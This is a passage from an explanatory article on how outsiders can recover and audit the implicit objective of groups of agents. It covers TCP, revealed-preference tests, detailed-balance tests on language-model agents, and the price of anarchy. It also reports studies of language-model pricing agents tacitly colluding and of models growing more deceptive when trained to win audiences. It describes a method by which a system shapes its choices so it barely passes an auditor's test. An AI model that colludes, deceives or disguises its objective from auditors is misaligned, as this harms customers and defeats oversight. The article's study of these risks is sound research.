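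Itkin also checked whether some well-known results of such simulations reflect the agents' behavior. EconAgent, a simulated economy of language-model households, reproduces Okun's law, a relation between unemployment and economic output. Itkin found that households following a rule with no economic behavior also reproduce the law, because the simulation's accounting produces it. The same check would be useful for any function proposed as a group's implicit objective. If agents that ignore their payoffs and their neighbors raise the function just as reliably, its increase is not evidence of what the group is optimizing.

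## Can the objective be recovered and audited?

How much an outsider can learn about a group's implicit objective depends on their access. An auditor who knows every agent's payoffs can calculate whether the group has a potential function and what it is. One who sees only behavior has to infer the function, and many functions usually fit. An auditor who can also intervene, by changing prices, restricting actions or removing agents, can rule out some of these functions. Even then, the auditor can't tell from behavior alone whom the group is hurting, because that depends partly on the dᵢ terms in the agents' payoffs, which don't affect anyone's choices.

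### Two explanations for one equilibrium

Suppose two firms each produce 5 units. The auditor knows that the price is 25 minus total output, but doesn't know what a unit costs to make. If it costs 10, the firms are in the Nash equilibrium of the earlier Cournot game, and their outputs maximize that game's potential. If it costs only 5, the firms are behaving like a cartel, because their joint profit, (x₁ + x₂)(20 − x₁ − x₂), is highest at a total output of 10. The price is 15 in both cases, so the auditor couldn't tell which function the firms are maximizing by watching them longer under the same conditions.

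Changing the conditions would.

| Change | Competing firms, unit cost 10 | Cartel, unit cost 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 each | 5 each |
| A regulator limits firm 1 to 4 units | Firm 2 makes 5.5 | Firm 2 makes 6 |
| A tax adds 3 to the unit cost | Total output 8 | Total output 8.5 |
| A third firm enters (and joins any cartel) | Total output 11.25 | Total output 10 |

Each change moves the peaks of the two functions by different amounts, but the differences are small, so noisy data could hide them. The auditor must also consider the right candidates, because infinitely many other functions fit a single equilibrium, including −(x₁ − 5)² − (x₂ − 5)², which doesn't explain why the firms are there.

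### How theorists found TCP's objective

Internet congestion control is probably the best example of people finding an implicit objective in a system that was already running. According to the lecture slides *tcp modeling*, the internet had its first congestion collapse in October 1986, when a 400-yard connection in Berkeley slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In 1988 Van Jacobson proposed a remedy for TCP, the protocol that controls how fast most computers send data. In the Reno version, a sender raises its limit on packets in transit by one after each round trip without a loss, and halves the limit when a packet is lost.

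These rules contain no explicit objective, and the theory came later. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, proved a broad class of such rules stable by showing that "the network's implicit objective function" is a Lyapunov function, which moves in only one direction as the system runs. *Network Utility Maximization Revisited* (2016) calls this perhaps the first mathematical justification for a scheme that TCP already used. Low (2003), in *A duality model of TCP and queue management algorithms*, extended the approach to Reno and other versions of TCP. Low treats congestion as a price that the network charges and senders as buyers who decide how much to send at that price.

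For Reno, we can derive the function from the rules. Suppose a sender transmits x packets per second, a round trip takes τ seconds, and the network loses a share p of the packets.

1. One extra packet per round trip raises the rate by 1/τ every τ seconds, or by 1/τ² per second.
2. The sender loses px packets per second, and each loss cuts its rate by x/2, so losses lower the rate by px²/2 per second.
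3. The rate stops changing when these two effects cancel, which happens when p = 2/(τ²x²).
4. A buyer who paid p per packet and maximized U(x) − px would stop where U′(x) = p.
5. The sender therefore settles where such a buyer would if U′(x) = 2/(τ²x²), which gives U(x) = −2/(τ²x).

When everyone uses Reno, the rates settle where the sum of these utilities is as high as the links' capacity allows. *An Empirical Validation of a Duality Model of TCP and Queue Management* (Athuraliya and Low, 2001) checked the model in simulations.

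Even when the rules are known, the recovered objective depends on how one models them. In step 1, we could assume that only packets that arrive raise the rate. The increase is then (1 − p)/τ² per second, the loss rate becomes 2/(2 + τ²x²), and U becomes an arctangent. *Fairness of TCP*, a 2001 mailing-list post, explains that the two versions nearly agree when losses are rare. With 10 packets in transit, both give a loss rate of about 2%. With 2 packets in transit, the original version gives 50% and the new one 33%. An auditor with data only from fast connections could not tell the two versions apart, and might then make bad predictions about slow connections.

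A later version of TCP, called Vegas, reacts to delay and is designed to keep only a few packets waiting in the network's queues. *On-Line End-to-End Congestion Control* gives Vegas's objective as a weighted sum of the logarithms of the senders' rates. Because this objective differs from Reno's, Vegas divides capacity among senders differently. Suppose two links in a row can each carry 1 unit of traffic. A long connection uses both links, and two short connections use one each. With equal round-trip times and weights, the two objectives lead to the following rates.

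| What the rates maximize | Long connection | Each short connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegas: sum of log x | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Reno: sum of −1/x | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Total traffic | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Knowing the function doesn't tell us which rules produced it. *Communication-Efficient Algorithms For Distributed Optimization* (2013) notes that researchers have modeled the protocols Vegas, FAST and Scalable TCP with the same weighted logarithm. The function describes where the rates settle, but not how quickly or smoothly they get there, so engineers can try to improve performance by changing the rules. *Control Reconfiguration of Dynamical Systems for Improved Performance via Reverse- and Forward-engineering* (2020) gives conditions under which a system's existing rules amount to gradient descent on some objective, then looks for rules that perform better. Its examples include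 heating systems, power grids and the internet.

In 2001 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou asked which game has TCP as its Nash equilibrium. *On incremental deployability* (2018) offers an answer in which TCP is an algorithm for optimizing social welfare. Social welfare here is the sum of the programs' utilities, which are derived from a rule for halving a number. The derivation doesn't show that the people who use the programs value speed in the same way.

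The theorists also had the advantage of knowing each sender's rule, which they could write as a short equation. An auditor of AI agents may have a complete copy of a language model and still lack such an equation.

### Testing purchases for a shared function

When the rules are unknown, an auditor can sometimes test whether any potential would explain the agents' choices. The method comes from revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they buy at different prices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes the standard result for one buyer, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, and Rahul Deb's extension to groups.

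Suppose two AI agents buy computing time and storage for their owners.

| | Prices (computing, storage) | Agent 1 buys | Agent 2 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Day 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

On day 1, agent 1 spends 5 when the bundle it buys on day 2 would have cost 4. If it is maximizing a utility that rises with each good, it must prefer the day 1 bundle. On day 2 it again spends 5 when the other bundle would have cost 4, so it must prefer the day 2 bundle. No fixed utility function can explain both choices. Afriat proved that only contradictions of this type, including longer cycles, can rule out such a function. Agent 2's choices contain no such contradiction, because each day it spends 4 and the other bundle would have cost 5.

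In a game, agent 1's preferences may depend on what agent 2 buys, so agent 1's choices might look inconsistent only because agent 2's purchases changed. Deb tests whether a single potential function could account for both agents' choices. If the potential is concave, the agents' equilibrium purchases maximize it within everyone's budget. The data here pass the test because agent 2 could not have afforded its day 2 bundle on day 1, so the pair's day 1 choice doesn't show that the potential is higher for the day 1 purchases. The data would fail if agent 2 had bought the same bundles as agent 1. On each day, both agents could then have afforded the other day's bundle with money left over, so the potential would have to be higher for each day's purchases than for the other's, which is impossible.

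With more data, a computer has to check whether numbers φ and positive weights λ exist such that, for every pair of observations k and s,

φₛ − φₖ ≤ Σᵢ λₖᵢ αₖ · (βₛᵢ − βₖᵢ),

where αₖ lists the prices in observation k and βₖᵢ lists what agent i bought. If they exist, φₖ is a possible value of the potential in observation k. For ten agents and 100 observations, this means 10,000 linear inequalities in 1,100 unknowns, which takes very little computing.

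The test can reject a shared function, which makes it more useful than testing for equilibrium alone. Krishnamurthy points out that in games without a potential, the corresponding conditions may fit any data. If each agent's tastes can depend on what the others do, and the others do something different each time, any choice can be optimal. But the example shows that the potential test is also lenient. Two observations no longer contradict each other if even one agent can't afford the other day's bundle, so large groups may pass easily unless prices vary a lot.

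Passing the test also leaves many possible functions, since any increasing transformation of a valid one works too. Failing it may mean that the group has no potential, that its potential has several peaks (the test assumes a concave one), or that the agents had not reached equilibrium.

A related test checks for deliberate coordination, in which the group's purchases maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as a cartel's would. It requires only the group's total purchases and a minimum for each member's purchases, but it is harder to compute because some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

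Noise can make a real maximizer fail the test. For single agents, Krishnamurthy describes a version of the test that finds the smallest relaxation of Afriat's inequalities that the data would satisfy, then compares it with how much relaxation noise alone could require. The auditor can limit the chance of wrongly rejecting a maximizer to, say, 5%. An auditor who sets the prices can choose them to lower the chance of wrongly accepting an agent that maximizes nothing.

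### Estimating payoffs from imperfect play

In inverse game theory, the researcher instead assumes a general form for the payoffs and estimates its unknown parameters from behavior. *Learning Rationality in Potential Games* (Clarke, Dragotto and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method for regulators who see a game's equilibria under varying conditions but not the agents' payoffs. The method worked well in experiments on Cournot and congestion games. However, it assumes that the game has a potential, so it can't provide evidence that there is one.

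*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) avoids that assumption. For each candidate set of payoffs, the method adds up how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own action. The estimate is the candidate with the smallest total. Suppose two Cournot firms produce x₁ = 5.2 and x₂ = 4.9, and each earns a − x₁ − x₂ per unit, where a is unknown. If a were 15, firm 1 could gain 0.0225 by cutting its output to 5.05, and firm 2 could gain nothing. If a were 15.15, each firm could gain about 0.0056, for a total of about 0.011. This is the lowest total for any value of a, so the estimate is 15.15. The observed outputs are not an exact equilibrium under either value, and the method doesn't require them to be.

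Feik and colleagues tried this on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms sold in seven markets and had no exact potential. An established method, which fits the mathematical conditions for equilibrium to the observed actions, did as well as the new method when the data were almost exact. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the firms' outputs, the established method's predictions got sharply worse, and adding more noisy observations made them worse still. The new method's predictions got worse much more slowly as noise increased.

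An auditor could therefore estimate the payoffs and then apply the four-move cycle test to the estimates. This is reasonable but risky, because Feik and colleagues warn that parameters can be wrong even when the predictions are perfect. If different payoffs predict the same behavior under the conditions seen so far, some of them may have a potential while others have none.

The estimates also depend on how the auditor assumes the agents behave. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares estimates based on different theories of behavior in simulated traffic and other small games, and finds trade-offs between them. In one of its models, both players make noisy choices at the same time, whereas in log-linear learning they take turns. In the earlier file-format game, at β = 1, agents who take turns match formats 83% of the time, but agents with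 the same payoffs who choose simultaneously match only 57% of the time. An auditor who saw 57% and wrongly assumed that the agents took turns would greatly underestimate how much they care about matching.

### Looking for loops in language models

Physicists have tried a more direct approach with language models, without using any theory of payoffs. If transitions between states satisfy detailed balance, going around any loop of states is equally likely in either direction. An observer can therefore check for a potential by counting transitions.

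*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (December 2025) reports such a test. In the main task, a model received a word whose letters added up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and had to reply with another such word. WIZARDS might lead to BUZZY. The researchers collected 20,000 replies from each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13, too few to test loops properly. GPT-5 Nano produced 645. Its data contained 140 sets of three words with transitions in both directions between every pair. The two directions around these loops were about equally likely, within measurement error.

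The researchers also studied an agent that used several language models to propose formulas for a dataset. They recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas and fitted a potential that made uphill moves as rare and as small as possible, using the physics convention in which the agent tends to move downhill. Under detailed balance, the difference in potential between two formulas should equal the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of moving in each direction. The correlation between these two quantities was 0.92.

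The researchers used the same transitions to fit the potential and to test it, so the fit alone can produce some correlation. To measure this effect, they repeated the analysis after choosing each transition's destination at random, and again with simulated data that obeyed detailed balance. They also built "random agents" that used the model's reply only as a seed for generating the next state, so the states had no meaning for the model.

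| Agent | Pairs of states compared | Correlation | Random destinations | Detailed balance built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, several models | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random agent, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random agent, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

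The random agents show that the test can fail, and the gap between them and the formula agent is large. The five-letter words are a less convincing case.

The test also leaves out any loop that the agent always follows in the same direction, like the one in matching pennies, because it requires transitions in both directions. Of roughly 20,000 pairs of formulas with a transition between them, only about 7% met this requirement. The researchers checked the one-way pairs against a weaker condition, which most of them met, but most of these transitions had occurred only once.

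The fitted potential is a list of numbers, one for each formula. To find out what it rewards, the researchers searched for an equation that would predict it from a formula's features, such as its complexity. The best equation had 49 parameters. Among the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%, 69.56% lowered the potential given by this equation, 25.83% raised it and the rest left it unchanged. The agent's task was to fit the data, but it tended to choose formulas with a low potential even when they didn't fit the data better. An audit should look for this type of finding.

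### A potential that training creates

Nobody knew what potential to expect in those experiments, but a November 2026 follow-up, *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026), compares the recovered function with a known reward. Song and Zhu trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on two tasks. In one, it repeatedly chose which of eight safety tests to run next. In the other, it moved among 12 checkpoints in a physics problem. The reward depended only on the test or checkpoint it chose, and the prompt didn't show the rewards.

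Such training should create a potential because the reward depends only on the state reached. Let Qᵢⱼ be the untrained model's probability of moving from state i to state j, and let uⱼ be the reward for arriving at j. If training raises the expected reward while penalizing departures from the original model, the ideal trained model moves from i to j with probability proportional to Qᵢⱼe^(uⱼ/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A trip around a loop visits the same states in either direction, so the total reward is the same both ways. The reward therefore adds no directional bias, and as β falls, it increasingly outweighs any such bias in the original model.

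The results mostly agree with this account. The correlation between the fitted potential and the transition probabilities increased over eight rounds of training in both tasks. Song and Zhu also compared the potential, which they fitted without using the rewards, with the one that the rewards imply. The two had a correlation of 0.86 for the safety tests and 0.61 for the physics problem. An auditor who relied on the fitted potential for the physics problem would therefore have ranked some checkpoints wrongly.

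The researchers then added rewards that depended on the move itself as well as on where it led, which resembles adding a harmonic component to a game. The model still learned to earn more reward, but as these extra rewards grew, the correlation after training fell from 0.78 to 0.46. An agent can thus learn to earn more reward even when a potential describes its behavior less well.

### What a test of a selfish group would need

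Both studies follow one agent as it moves between states, so they don't show what happens when several agents with different rewards affect one another. *Physics of Agents* fitted an energy function to whole groups, but those agents had no payoffs. A test of a selfish group would have to treat joint actions as states and give each agent its own reward. The experimenters would know these rewards but not use them when fitting the function.

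The experimenters would also need a game that should fail the test. Matching pennies is a good choice because log-linear learning makes one direction around its loop much more likely than the other. At β = 0.5, each step is e times as likely as its reverse, so the full loop of four moves is about 55 times as likely in one direction. At β = 1, the ratio is almost 3,000, so the experimenters might never see a complete reverse loop. They would need agents that choose randomly enough to make reverse loops observable, or a way to place the group in a chosen joint action and sample what happens next.

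Controlling when agents move would be essential, because data from simultaneous moves can pass the detailed-balance test and still give the wrong answer about what the agents' incentives favor. If the two agents in the file-format game choose simultaneously at β = 1, their transitions satisfy detailed balance exactly. The pair spends 48% of its time with both on A, 21% in each of the two mismatched states, and 9% with both on B. The potential recovered from these transitions therefore ranks a mismatch above matching on B, although both agents prefer matching on B.

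### What an audit costs

Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. Song and Zhu drew 4,096 samples from every state in each round, and doing the same here would take 40 billion samples per round. Knowing the payoffs removes the need for repeated samples, but there are still about 1.76 billion four-move cycles to check.

An auditor therefore has to work with samples. If 3,000 randomly chosen cycles all sum to zero, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all cycles fail. Almost 1.8 million cycles could still fail, however, and the group might spend most of its time in them. The auditor could reasonably concentrate on cycles close to the joint actions that the group visits, although the group could move to others if conditions change.

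Knowing something about the structure of the game can reduce the work needed to recover the objective much more than clever sampling can. If the ten agents are interchangeable, only the number choosing each action matters, which leaves just 1,001 possibilities. Copies of one model with the same instructions might be interchangeable, but agents working for different owners probably would not be.

### Inference in advertising markets

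Auditing is easier if theory already supplies the objective. In first-price pacing, the equilibrium maximizes a version of budget-weighted Nash welfare, so the auditor only has to estimate its value and related quantities. *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing for First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (Liao and Kroer, 2023) treats the ads sold so far as a random sample from an endless supply. Liao and Kroer solve the convex program for the sample and use the result to estimate the long-run equilibrium. They also derive confidence intervals for revenue, welfare and the pacing multipliers.

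These methods require each advertiser's budget and how much it values each ad. Platforms have this information, but outsiders normally don't. Bids are a poor substitute for values. In the earlier example with budgets of $1.50 and $0.50 and multipliers of 2/3 and 1/3, both buyers bid $0.67 on ad B, although buyer 2 values it twice as much as buyer 1 does.

An auditor who assumes the market is in equilibrium could compute budget-weighted Nash welfare from budgets and multipliers alone. In equilibrium, an advertiser's utility is its budget divided by its multiplier. This gives utilities of 2.25 and 1.50 in the example, so budget-weighted Nash welfare is 1.5 log 2.25 + 0.5 log 1.50, or about 1.42. Checking that the market is in equilibrium would also require the advertisers' values.

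Platforms can also run experiments, but showing a new feature to a random half of users can give misleading results because advertisers spend from one budget across both halves. If the feature makes ads more attractive, advertisers may spend more on the users who have it and less on the others, which exaggerates the feature's effect. Platforms often deal with this by splitting each advertiser's budget and running two separate markets. They then have only one observation of each market, however many users there are. Liao and Kroer show how to calculate valid confidence intervals by using the randomness in which ad slots go to which market. Like their other results, this one assumes that both markets reach equilibrium.

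### Predictions under new conditions

Even an excellent fit is evidence only about conditions similar to those in the data. An auditor who mistook the cartel in the earlier example for two competing firms would predict every day's output correctly until a tax or a new competitor arrived. Training can also change an agent's behavior in one setting but not in another. Song and Zhu found that training a model on safety tests hardly changed its behavior on the physics problem, so an auditor who examined only that problem would have missed the effect of the training.

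The agents may also respond to the audit. Krishnamurthy describes how a radar system that expects an adversary to apply Afriat's test can adjust its choices so that they barely pass, which makes it hard for the adversary to tell that the radar is maximizing anything. In numerical examples, small sacrifices in performance were enough to hide the radar's utility function significantly. The method is for a single system that knows its own utility function, so a group whose members don't know their shared potential couldn't use it directly. But any member could still disguise its own payoffs, and an auditor who reconstructed the potential from those payoffs would get it wrong.

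## How far the group's objective departs from what designers wanted

Mathematicians can prove that selfish driving adds at most a third to total delay on certain road networks. No comparable guarantee covers groups in general, so researchers who study pricing programs or teams of language models have to measure how far the results depart from what designers or regulators wanted.

### How much selfish driving can cost

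The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It is the ratio of the total delay in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total delay. A ratio of 1 means that selfish driving adds no delay.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a network of any size or shape if traffic is a continuous flow and the delay on each road grows linearly with the number of cars. To prove it, suppose road e takes aₑx + bₑ minutes when x cars use it. Let xₑ be the traffic on that road in equilibrium, yₑ the traffic under any other plan, and C the total delay.

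1. In equilibrium, every driver is already on a fastest route. If travel times stayed at their equilibrium values, no other plan could have a lower total, so C(x) ≤ Σₑ yₑ(aₑxₑ + bₑ).
2. For any two numbers, xy ≤ x²/4 + y², because (x/2 − y)² can't be negative.
3. Using this for each road, the right side in step 1 is at most Σₑ aₑxₑ²/4 + Σₑ(aₑyₑ² + bₑyₑ), which is at most C(x)/4 + C(y).
4. Three quarters of C(x) is therefore at most C(y), so C(x) is at most 4/3 of C(y).

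The earlier two-road example already reaches this limit. Total delay is 100 if everyone takes the variable road and 75 at best, and a larger network can't make that ratio worse.

The limit depends on delays being linear. Suppose one road always takes 1 minute and another takes xᵈ minutes, where x is the share of traffic that uses it. In equilibrium, everyone takes the second road and needs 1 minute. A planner would move some drivers to the first road, which would barely affect them and would speed up the second road for everyone else. The price of anarchy is 4/3 when d is 1, 2.15 when d is 4, and 18 when d is 100, and it grows without limit as d increases. Traffic engineers often use formulas with a fourth power, so d = 4 is a plausible case.

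### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968 Dietrich Braess found that adding a road can make selfish drivers worse off. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes when T drivers use them. The roads from Start to B and from A to End always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and each needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

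The city then builds a link from A to B that takes almost no time. The first driver to use it goes from Start to A, across the link, and from B to End, which takes about 40 minutes and saves 25. Other drivers follow until all 4,000 use the link, and each trip then takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back, because either old route now takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

| | Minutes per driver | Total delay (minutes) | Potential |
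|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 65.0 | 260,000 | 220,000 |
| Link, selfish drivers | 80.0 | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| Link, best possible plan | 64.7 | 259,000 | 208,000 |

Selfish drivers lower the potential with each route change, and the link lets them lower it much further than before, but total delay rises by 60,000 minutes. In the best possible plan, only 500 drivers would use the link, and the average trip would be about 19 seconds shorter than without the link. The price of anarchy (the average trip time with selfish drivers divided by the best possible average) is 80/64.7, or 1.24, which is within the limit of 4/3.

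A city that tested the link with a single car would have measured a saving of 25 minutes. Developers who test a new capability on one agent could make the same mistake, because the loss appears only once the other agents have it too.

### Why most groups have no such limit

With linear delays, the potential is between half of total delay and all of it, so drivers who minimize the potential keep total delay fairly close to its minimum. In games in general, the two functions need not be related.

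*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who each hand their decisions to an AI agent. It proves that even if every agent has exactly its owner's preferences and always plays its best response, the owners can lose almost everything at stake in the only equilibrium.

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has higher payoffs, so that mutual cooperation gives each player 98, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 99 while the other player gets −1. Each player still gains exactly 1 by defecting, so the potential is the same as in the original game, and the players still end up at mutual defection. But they now give up 98 each instead of 1. Sourbut and colleagues compare games by dividing the average loss by the range from the players' worst payoffs to their best. The loss is one third of that range in the original game and 98% in this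 one. Raising the payoff for cooperation further can bring it arbitrarily close to 100%.

Agents who want nearly the same thing can also lose almost all of the welfare available to them. In a game called the traveler's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, each gets that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the agent who named it and minus 2 for the other. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so both agents would much rather both name 100 than both name 2. But if both name 100, either can get 101 by switching to 99. The other then does best to name 98, and so on until both name 2, which is the only equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, the share of welfare lost approaches 100% even as the players' preferences become almost identical.

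There is also a limit on how much the owners can lose, but calculating it requires knowing how competent the agents are, how well they cooperate, and how closely they share their owners' preferences. Even flawless agents that cooperate perfectly may not maximize the owners' total welfare, because they may give some owners more weight than that total does.

### How sellers can escape the price war

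Competing shops face something like the traveler's dilemma, since each gains by charging slightly less than the others. But shops set prices repeatedly, which can change the result, as it did for the Cournot agents.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. They learned to punish a rival's price cut and then return to high prices. This took so much training that some economists doubted it would happen in real markets. Researchers have since put language models, which need no such training, into the same type of market.

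Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used a version with four sellers. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the products are similar but not identical. If seller i charges pᵢ, it sells to a share e^(4(2 − pᵢ))/D of possible customers, where

D = 1 + Σⱼ e^(4(2 − pⱼ)),

and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. A seller's profit is this share times pᵢ − 1. A single round of this market has an ordinal potential,

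P = Σᵢ [log(pᵢ − 1) + 4(2 − pᵢ)] − log D,

as long as prices are above cost. When one seller changes its price, P changes by the same amount as the logarithm of that seller's profit.

| All four sellers charge | Profit per seller | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive price) | 0.08 | 2.20 |
| 2.05 (monopoly price) | 0.20 | −2.09 |

The potential is highest at a price of 1.33, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Joint profit is highest at 2.05, the price a monopolist owning all four firms would choose. Sellers who care only about the current round would undercut each other from 2.05 down to 1.33. In Lee's example, a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08.

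Now suppose the sellers expect to meet in many more rounds, and that any price cut makes all of them charge 1.33 from then on. The most profitable cut, to about 1.60, gains a seller about 0.15 once but costs it 0.12 in every later round, so a patient seller is worse off after two rounds of punishment. If a seller values each round's profit at δ times that of the round before, cutting is unprofitable when δ is at least 0.56. Selfish sellers can therefore keep charging the price that maximizes their joint profit, even though it is far from the price at which the potential peaks.

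Charging 1.33 in every round is also an equilibrium, and so are many prices in between, so we can't tell from theory alone which function a group of patient sellers will optimize.

### What language-model sellers charge

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran this market with two GPT-4 agents. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. They told the agents to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level under both prompts they tried. The prompt that stressed profit led to substantially higher prices than the one that mentioned selling more by undercutting.

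The researchers also found evidence for the explanation based on punishment. When they rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices than it otherwise would have. This is stronger evidence than the agents' stated reasons, which may not reflect why they acted as they did. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

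*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varied how far ahead the agents looked. Two agents prompted to care about future profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. Two agents that cared only about immediate profit didn't raise them, and a mixed pair raised them by 10%. The market was the same each time, so the results fit the theory of repeated play well.

Lee tested cheap models from four companies with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows results from the last 50 rounds. Profit is scaled so that 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level.

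| Sellers | Average price | Profit on this scale | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The pairs of Gemini and Claude came close to maximizing joint profit. The GPT agents served neither their owners nor their customers. In 14 of 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many customers bought nothing. Four of the Gemini runs got stuck at 3.00, the price every Gemini agent happened to choose in the first round, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. An observer who saw only the steady high prices might wrongly conclude that these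 sellers were maximizing joint profit.

Profits were also uneven in mixed markets. Gemini tended to keep prices high, while its rivals charged a few cents less and earned more. An authority that punished whichever seller led prices upward could therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

The same model can also behave very differently depending on how a firm sets it up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two kinds of agent in a market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. One kind saw its rival's past prices and set a new price every round. The other saw only summaries of its own results and updated its pricing every 25 or 50 rounds. Buyers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when agents of the first kind competed with each other, but 95% when agents of the second kind did.

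In a market with demand like Lee's, hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the increase in prices. Letting the agent choose a range of prices with probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Information about rivals seems to matter most, although results varied widely between runs. Training for long-run reward doesn't necessarily lead to high prices. When the researchers tested PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that aims for long-run reward, it moved toward competitive prices in five of its seven markets.

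Lee cites some real-world evidence from German petrol stations. Profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Such data can't show whether the software learned to avoid price wars or just responded faster than people had.

Where high prices suit the sellers' owners, the group's objective departs from what a competition authority wants. If the authority wanted the lowest prices that cover costs, even the competitive price in Lee's market would be too high, because at 1.33 it is a third above cost.

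### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured a different harm caused by competition. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that people would prefer to a rival's.

The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated readers, each with a different personality and all running on GPT-4o-mini, commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the message that most readers preferred. Text feedback did the same and also trained it to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou compared each trained model with the original on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

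They report that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are the percentage points by which the share of comparisons won exceeded 50%. The sales and votes pairs combine figures from different training runs. The table shows each gain next to the change in deception or disinformation from the same run.

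| Task and model | Training | Comparisons won | False content before | False content after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
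| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The largest increase is from about one post in 60 to one in 21. In the last row, disinformation fell while engagement rose, so winning an audience doesn't always require more false content. Still, the kinds of harmful content El and Zou looked for increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although they had instructed the models to be truthful. Human participants also favored the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original's in 56.2% of choices.

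The study measures side effects of competition and doesn't infer a function that the competitors jointly increase, but it suggests how such a function could come to favor deception. The training rewards whatever wins readers over and has no penalty for misleading them. If two rival sellers both trained their models this way, each would presumably still win about half the time, but their customers would read more false claims.

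### Teams that share a goal

Groups can also depart from what designers wanted when their members aren't competing. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of language models with a single copy of the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

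The study uses 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. In ten of them, a simulated consulting firm writes a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wants higher profits. These ten tasks are based on cases in which US agencies accused companies of breaking the law. The firm's managers, specialists and interns email each other as they work. In the other two tasks, a team of programmers builds either a news recommendation system or a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. False stories attract more views, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as sending them home, so the most profitable system does harm.

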